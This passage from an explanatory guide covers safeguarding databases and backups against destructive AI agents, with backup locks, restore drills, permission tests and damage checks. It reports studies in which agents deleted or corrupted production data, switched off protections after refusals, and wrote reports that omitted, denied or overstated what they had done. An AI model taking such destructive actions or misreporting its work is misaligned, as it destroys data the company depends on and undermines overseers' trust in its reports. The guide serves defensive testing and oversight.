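People using a separate identity can still make mistakes, and an agent may gain access to it in a way nobody anticipated. Some services offer write-once storage with a *retention lock*, which prevents anyone from deleting or changing a backup until a set period has passed. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a vault for backups of storage volumes that can enforce such a minimum period, though the setting is optional.

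Even with a lock, deleting the whole project might remove the vault too. According to Google Cloud's *Backup and DR release notes*, from 1 November 2026 its backup service automatically places a *lien*, a block on deletion, on any project that contains locked backups. Customers can also require more than one person to approve removing the lien, so that neither the administrator who set up the agent nor an agent using that administrator's account can remove it alone.

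After his own deletion incident, Grigorev added several weaker barriers. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, enabled versioning for copies in Amazon's file storage, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He admits that anyone with a command line can switch off the deletion protection first. Like confirmations that an agent can complete alone, it stops a single careless command but not an agent that responds to the refusal by switching the protection off. Keeping the backups outside Terraform is the more important change, because `terraform destroy` removes only what is in the state file.

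A lock also prevents anyone from deleting corrupted backups, or from deleting good ones early to save money. If a customer asks the company to erase their personal data, the locked copies will contain it until the lock expires. Restoring one of those copies would bring the data back into production, so the company needs a list of erasures to repeat after a restore.

A lock also doesn't create new backups. If an agent disables the nightly backup job and the lock lasts 30 days, the existing backups look safe for a month, until the last one expires. An alarm that goes off when no new backup has arrived for a day would catch this, provided the agent can't turn off the alarm.

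### Whether the backup restores

Kaya and colleagues used scripted mistakes in part of their study to test each vendor's minimum backup setup. On three of the four engines, the setup combined a full copy with a log of later changes. To recover, the researchers restored the copy and replayed the log up to just before the mistake.

| Engine | Backup | Mistakes with permanent loss, no backup | With backup |
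|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Copy of the whole server, plus log | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| MySQL | Dump of the application's databases, plus log | 18 of 21 | 0 |
| MariaDB | Dump of the application's databases, plus log | 18 of 21 | 0 |
| SQLite | Copy of the database file | 15 of 17 | 0 |

This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but it doesn't estimate how often a backup would save a real company. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no ordinary changes in between, and the mistakes didn't touch the backup files. In practice, backups also fail because a disk fills up, a password changes, or nobody turned them on. By default, MySQL keeps a log, MariaDB doesn't, and PostgreSQL keeps one but doesn't archive it.

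On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore recovered the data but left in place a superuser account (one with every permission) that a scripted mistake had created. These engines store accounts separately from the application's databases, so a dump of those databases doesn't include accounts, and restoring it doesn't remove new ones. PostgreSQL's restore covered the whole server and removed the extra account. After an incident on MySQL or MariaDB, someone has to compare the list of accounts with what it should be. Otherwise, the next agent could find the leftover administrator login. Kaya and colleagues didn't test a dump that includes the system's own tables.

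Grigorev had never tried a complete restore before he needed one. He now tests his backups automatically every night. About an hour after AWS makes its backup, a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. If that works, the program stops the new database and keeps it as a spare until the next one is ready, then deletes it. The count shows that the backup can be restored, but a backup missing the last week of homework would still pass. Checking the date of the newest record in each important table would catch that.

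A program that deletes a database every night can, like an agent, delete the wrong one, so its account should have permission to delete only test copies.

Railway's guide describes a similar drill that a person can run by hand, and advises recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. But the drill creates its test database on the production server, logs in with the production password, and ends with the command `DROP DATABASE restore_drill`. An agent running these steps could delete the real database by getting one name wrong, and PostgreSQL can't roll that command back. Running the drill on a separate server removes this risk and also shows whether the company could recover if it lost the production server.

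### What separate backups cost

Storage is usually the smaller expense. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage. If the rental company's nightly dump takes up 20 gigabytes and it keeps 30 of them, the bill is

$$20 \times 30 \times 0.015 = 9$$

or $9 a month. Grigorev's spare database costs more than a file would, but because it is switched off, he pays only for its storage.

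A restore also loses whatever people entered after the last copy. If the rental company takes 300 bookings a day and backs up once a day, a deletion just before the next backup loses nearly 300 bookings. With hourly backups, it loses at most about 13. Replit's release notes *September 4, 2026* (2026) introduce scheduled backups that make one restore point a day, but only if the user turns them on. A continuous log of changes reduces the loss to the last few moments or minutes, if the log is also stored where the agent can't delete it. SQLite has no such log to replay, so restoring a copy of its file loses every later change.

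How long the company keeps its backups also matters. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27 days. If an agent corrupts some bookings on the 1st of the month and nobody notices until the 10th, every remaining daily backup contains the corrupted bookings. The company then has to restore a weekly backup, which might be several days older than the mistake, or copy the correct values from it by hand.

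The least visible drawback is the work of running another system. When someone in the forum thread suggested sending dumps to a different company, document8n objected to having to "setup and monitor an additional backend provider to backup my backend provider", and considered a bucket in the same project instead. The objection is fair, especially from a small team, because a second account has its own bill, passwords and alarms. A bucket in the same project would help if an agent deleted only the volume, but not if it deleted the project or found the bucket's credential. In those cases, even one dump a week in an unrelated account is a large improvement.

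## Testing the design and checking for damage afterwards

The rental company could set up all of these safeguards and still get one wrong. Somebody may have given a role a permission it doesn't need, or an old production password may still be on the staging server, and nobody will notice until an agent makes a mistake. Four tests can find such errors beforehand: permission tests, a script that imitates a reckless agent, repeated runs with a real model, and a timed restore. The permission tests and the script should come first because they are quick and give definite answers. If one SQL statement shows that the agent's account can drop the bookings table, the company doesn't need to run 30 sessions with a model to find out whether the agent would do it.

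The tests should run in a copy of the system, with invented data and the same accounts, permissions and settings as production. Otherwise, a test of whether an account can delete the production volume might delete it.

### Permission tests in both directions

A permission test logs in as the agent and tries one action. Jarmak checks both that allowed actions succeed and that forbidden ones fail, because an account with no permissions would pass a test of forbidden actions alone, and the people who need the agent to work would soon give it an administrator's password. In her scheme, the agent normally works under an ordinary identity, and a person can briefly grant it an escalated one that allows a single extra action. The table adds to hers a first row for the agent's everyday work and examples from the rental company.

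| Identity | Action | Required result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Each action the job needs | Succeeds | Counting cancelled bookings |
| Ordinary | A prohibited write | The enforcing system refuses | Deleting a booking |
| Escalated | The intended narrow action | Succeeds | Deleting one approved test booking |
| Escalated | Neighbouring destructive actions | The enforcing system refuses | Deleting a different booking |

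The configuration passes only if every row does. The forbidden actions should cover every credential in the inventory and the indirect routes to the backups, such as switching to the backup administrator's role.

The test script should send its requests straight to the database or API, so that a refusal can't come from a filter or a cautious model in front of it. It should also check why each request failed, since a misspelled table name or a dropped connection produces an error too. Kaya and colleagues counted how often each database refused an agent's statement. Their first count for MySQL, 40.5% of trials with the restricted role, included failed logins and syntax errors. When they counted only permission errors, the figure was 28.0%. On Kafka, the same automatic check missed the permission errors because they were worded differently. The script can also run each forbidden statement in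 the copy as an administrator. If it fails there too, the statement is faulty, and its failure in the test isn't evidence that the restriction works.

It may not be obvious which permissions a job needs. *Aletheia* (2026), a method for testing the permissions that coding agents' rule files request, runs the same task twice, once with every requested permission and once with one removed. If the second run still passes the task's tests, the agent could do without that permission. The agent may take a different route the second time, so a builder should check that the route is acceptable and that the agent didn't just use another credential. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If an agent can empty a table with either `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE`, each permission looks unnecessary when tested alone, but the task fails if both are removed.

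### A reckless script

Permission tests check single actions. A deliberately destructive script shows how much damage the permitted actions can do together. It runs with the agent's identity, tools and network connection. It deletes and updates rows without conditions, runs the staging cleanup on production, tries every credential on the machine and tries to destroy the backups. Because no model is involved, the result doesn't depend on whether a model stops for confirmation or runs out of turns. The 22 scripted mistakes that Kaya and colleagues published are a good starting list. They ran each combination of mistake and setup only once, because a script does the same thing every time.

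Suppose that after the test, every booking in the rental company's copy has the wrong status, but no booking is missing and the backups are intact. The company can then decide whether it could accept that result. If it couldn't, it should change the design before spending time on models.

The script tries only what its author thought of, so somebody other than the designer should write it.

The company also needs a check that detects the damage, and a broken check would make every later test look clean. Wang and colleagues test theirs with two scripts. The check must report harm after the reckless script has run in the copy with the hazard, and no harm after a careful script has done the job properly.

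### Running a real model with and without the hazard

Some permitted actions will remain risky, and the company needs to know how often the agent takes them. It should test the product it plans to use, with the same tools, standing instructions and approval settings. Sessions that went well while a person approved every step are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works alone at night.

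As in ROGUE-AI, the agent gets two versions of the same task, one with the hazard and one without. Testing the dangerous version is useful even though the company plans to use the safe one, because if the agent never does any harm in the dangerous version, the absence of harm in the safe version is no evidence that the fix works.

A test shouldn't reveal which behaviour it is checking. Wang and colleagues therefore avoided tool names such as `delete_prod_db` and rejected replications that added a warning or pressure missing from the original report. Models may also recognise a famous incident from their training data. When the team showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Harm occurred about as often in those 12 as in the rest, so recognition doesn't seem to have made the models much more careful.

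Tests should score harm separately from task completion. Jarmak describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which agents worked on tasks with planted risks. In 66% of 6,560 trials, the agent finished the task but also triggered a signal for unsafe behaviour. A company that checked only whether the agent finished the task would have counted those trials as successes.

It is worth running a cheap model told to be reckless before paying for many sessions. If even that model does no harm, the task may never lead to the hazard. In ROGUE-AI, this check flagged 44 of the 51 replications in which the five main models caused no harm, and 6 of the 55 in which they did cause harm.

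Three sessions per copy are too few. In one replication, about an agent that edited a wiki without approval, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions and later in 12 of 30. At that 40% rate, three sessions in a row would all be harmless about 22% of the time ($0.6^3$). Three sessions are also too few for comparing the copies. Even if all three sessions with the hazard caused harm and none of the three controls did, chance alone would produce a split that extreme 1 time in 20. If 7 of 15 sessions with the hazard caused harm and none of 15 controls did, the probability would be about 3 in 1,000.

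### What clean runs can prove

Suppose the agent does no harm in $n$ runs. Its true rate of harm, $p$, could still be above zero, and the Wilson method gives an upper bound for it. The method keeps every value of $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed rate, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ and the observed rate is 0, so the largest value it keeps satisfies

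$$p = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

Since $z^2$ is about 3.84, 15 clean runs give $3.84 / 18.84$, or about 20%.

| Clean runs | Highest rate of harm they leave open |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 381 | 1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common rule of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. An exact calculation shows that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, because an agent that failed that often would still get through ten in a row about 5% of the time. Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes a gate for agents' actions, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

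The formula assumes independent runs, and repeats of one task aren't independent. When Kaya and colleagues repeated a task with a different random seed, the result for permanent loss was the same in 94% to 96% of cases. Thirty repeats of one request may therefore be little better evidence about other requests than a single run. Varying the wording, the data and the task gives more information than adding repeats.

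A run also counts as clean only if the agent encountered the hazard. In 288 trials, no agent used the password that Kaya and colleagues had planted, which by the formula puts the rate below 1.3%, but no agent in those trials had seen the password. A session in which the model returned an empty reply, as happened with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in ROGUE-AI, doesn't count as clean either.

A low rate per run can still mean a high risk over a year. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on estimating whether agents could complete dangerous multi-step tasks, points out that an all-zero record is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in use comes from many. If the nightly cleanup agent has a 1% chance of destroying data each night, and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

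$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 97\%$$

So 381 clean runs can't rule out a nightly failure rate at which the company would almost certainly lose data within a year. Keeping the yearly risk below 5% would require a nightly rate under about 0.014%, and showing that would take roughly 27,000 clean runs.

Test runs in which the agent does no harm can't replace a permission that makes the harm impossible. If a database doesn't let an account drop tables, every attempt will fail, and one permission test establishes this for as long as the configuration stays the same. Test runs are more useful for finding problems, because a single harmful session is enough to show that something needs fixing. They are also the only way to estimate the risk from actions the agent has to be able to take, such as changing a booking's status.

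### A timed restore

For the last test, the reckless script destroys the data in the copy, and a person restores it from the backup without using the agent's identity or any credential on the agent's computer. A restore that needs either would fail in a real incident if the company had already blocked the agent's account. Needing them would also be a sign that the agent can reach the backups. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path.

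Ideally, the person testing the restore didn't set up the backups and works only from the written instructions. Timing starts when they receive the alert. Suppose they need 20 minutes to find the instructions, 45 to get access to the backup account, 30 to restore the data and 25 to check the result. The company then needs two hours to recover, although the restore takes only 30 minutes. It should also include those two hours when calculating how long the recovery window has to be.

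The test should include a realistic wait between the deletion and the recovery. Kaya and colleagues repeated their scripted recoveries with a ten-minute wait, which made no difference on the four engines in that part of the study. On ClickHouse, ten minutes would have been too long to wait before restoring a dropped table.

The clock stops only when the person has checked the row counts, the newest records and the list of accounts.

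### Finding damage afterwards

The simplest way to find damage is to compare the system before and after the agent's work. Before a session, a program with its own read-only account can record each table's row count and a checksum of its contents, which is a short value that changes when the contents do. It should also record the list of tables, accounts, permissions and settings. After the session, the program records all of this again and lists the differences. The records must be stored where the agent can't edit them.

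Checking only row counts would miss some of the damage agents did in the database study. One agent shortened how long Kafka keeps the production audit log from seven days to four, so entries would have been lost later. On ClickHouse, another agent renamed the orders table and never changed the name back. Every row was still there, but an application looking for `orders` would not have found it.

Checking a sample can also miss damage. Kaya and colleagues' main measure covered only the protected records. When they read the transcripts, they found agents that had deleted other production orders without touching a protected one. A wider check raised the number of trials with production losses from 612 to 698. They had tested their comparison on every engine by damaging data on purpose, but it could detect only the kinds of damage it was set up to check for.

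In a live system, customers keep making bookings while the agent works, so the comparison shows their changes as well. If the agent has its own account and the database logs changes by account, the company can separate the agent's changes from the customers'. This is much harder if the agent works under a programmer's account.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking. In the database study, agents did some kind of damage in 739 trials, and in 149 of these, about 20%, they left no usable account of it. In 123 of the 149, the agent wrote no report at all, nearly always because it had used up its turns. In the other 26, the report missed or denied the change; these were 4% of the 616 reports that agents wrote. The 149 and the 26 are both lower bounds, because the researchers reread only the 49 reports that an automatic check had flagged, 23 of which turned out to be accurate.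 Any misleading reports that passed the check aren't counted.

Wang and colleagues found much higher rates. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. One likely reason for the difference is that ROGUE-AI's agents often hadn't recognised the hazard, and an agent can't report damage it doesn't know it caused. Such a message reflects what the agent believed, which may be an honest mistake.

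Agents' reports on ordinary work often contain errors too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, the user had reported missing database tables, and the agent said its change ensured that the tables would exist. Because each block of SQL began with a comment, the agent's code discarded every statement, and the user found out when the same errors came back. Most of the false claims overstated success, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents conceal damage.

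An admission of failure seems to be more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built or improved other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. With only 21 cases, the error rate could be as high as 15% by the formula for clean runs, but it still makes sense to act on an admission at once and to check a claim of success.

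A company might instead ask a second agent to look for damage, but unlike a program that compares every table, the agent could skip part of the search without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

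Jarmak's rule is that the evidence should come from the system that holds the data. If an agent reports that it changed a cloud setting, somebody should read the setting back from the cloud service, because asking the agent to confirm the change only produces another report from the agent.

### When to repeat the tests

A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. Jarmak advises repeating the permission tests after any change to a role, a scope, a tool's endpoint or the ways one identity can act through another. A new credential on the agent's machine counts as such a change, even if nobody meant it for the agent. The hosting company can also change what a token permits without telling anyone, so it is sensible to run the permission tests and the reckless script on a schedule too. Both are scripts, so this takes almost no effort.

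A new model, a new tool or a changed system prompt calls for new model runs, even if no permission has changed. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI partly for this purpose. If a new model causes harm in a replication where earlier models caused none, the vendor has found a regression and can investigate it before release.

Running all the replications on one model, with three sessions per condition, cost from $0.54 for GPT-5.6-luna to $46.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at list prices, or at most 43 cents per replication. Building a new replication cost $1.80 on average, and the whole process, from collecting the report to testing five models, cost $3.28. These figures exclude people's time, and sessions with a real coding agent in a large project would be longer and more expensive. Still, the cost of the model is a poor reason not to repeat the tests, since a company probably spends more on making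 its test copy resemble production.

The restore needs repeating whenever the backup system changes, and also when the person who knows how it works leaves.

### The tests in one table

The company should run all of these tests in the copy. It should also run the permission tests in production, on an empty table or volume made for the purpose, in case production differs from the copy.

| Design feature | Test | Passing result | What a failure looks like |
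|---|---|---|---|
| Reading separate from deleting | Send a deletion through the read tool's account | The database refuses it | The deletion runs, or only a text filter stops it |
| Production separate from staging | From a staging session, use a production address and a production ID | A connection error or a refusal | Any production data in the reply |
| Narrow credentials | Try an action outside its purpose with every credential the agent can reach | A permission error each time | The action succeeds, or a credential turns up that nobody had listed |
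| Staged deletion | Open a deletion request as the agent, then try to approve it | The service refuses the approval and keeps the data | One identity completes both steps |
| Recovery window | Delete a volume, wait as long as a holiday weekend, then undo it | All the data returns | The window has closed, or nobody knows how to undo the deletion |
| Separate backups | Delete the original, then attack the backup with every identity the agent can use | The backup is intact | The backup disappears with the original, or a second request deletes it |
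| Limited total damage | Run the reckless script | Only damage the company has decided it can accept | Lost data that nobody expected |
| Agent's behaviour | At least 30 varied runs with the hazard and 30 without | No harm without the hazard, and some with it | Harm in the control, or runs that never reach the hazard |
| Working restore | A timed restore by a person without the agent's credentials | Complete data and correct accounts within the agreed time | The restore needs the agent's credentials, or takes longer than the business can wait |
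| Detection of damage | Damage some data on purpose, then run a careful script on a fresh copy | The check reports the damage and nothing else | The check misses the damage or reports normal work as harm |
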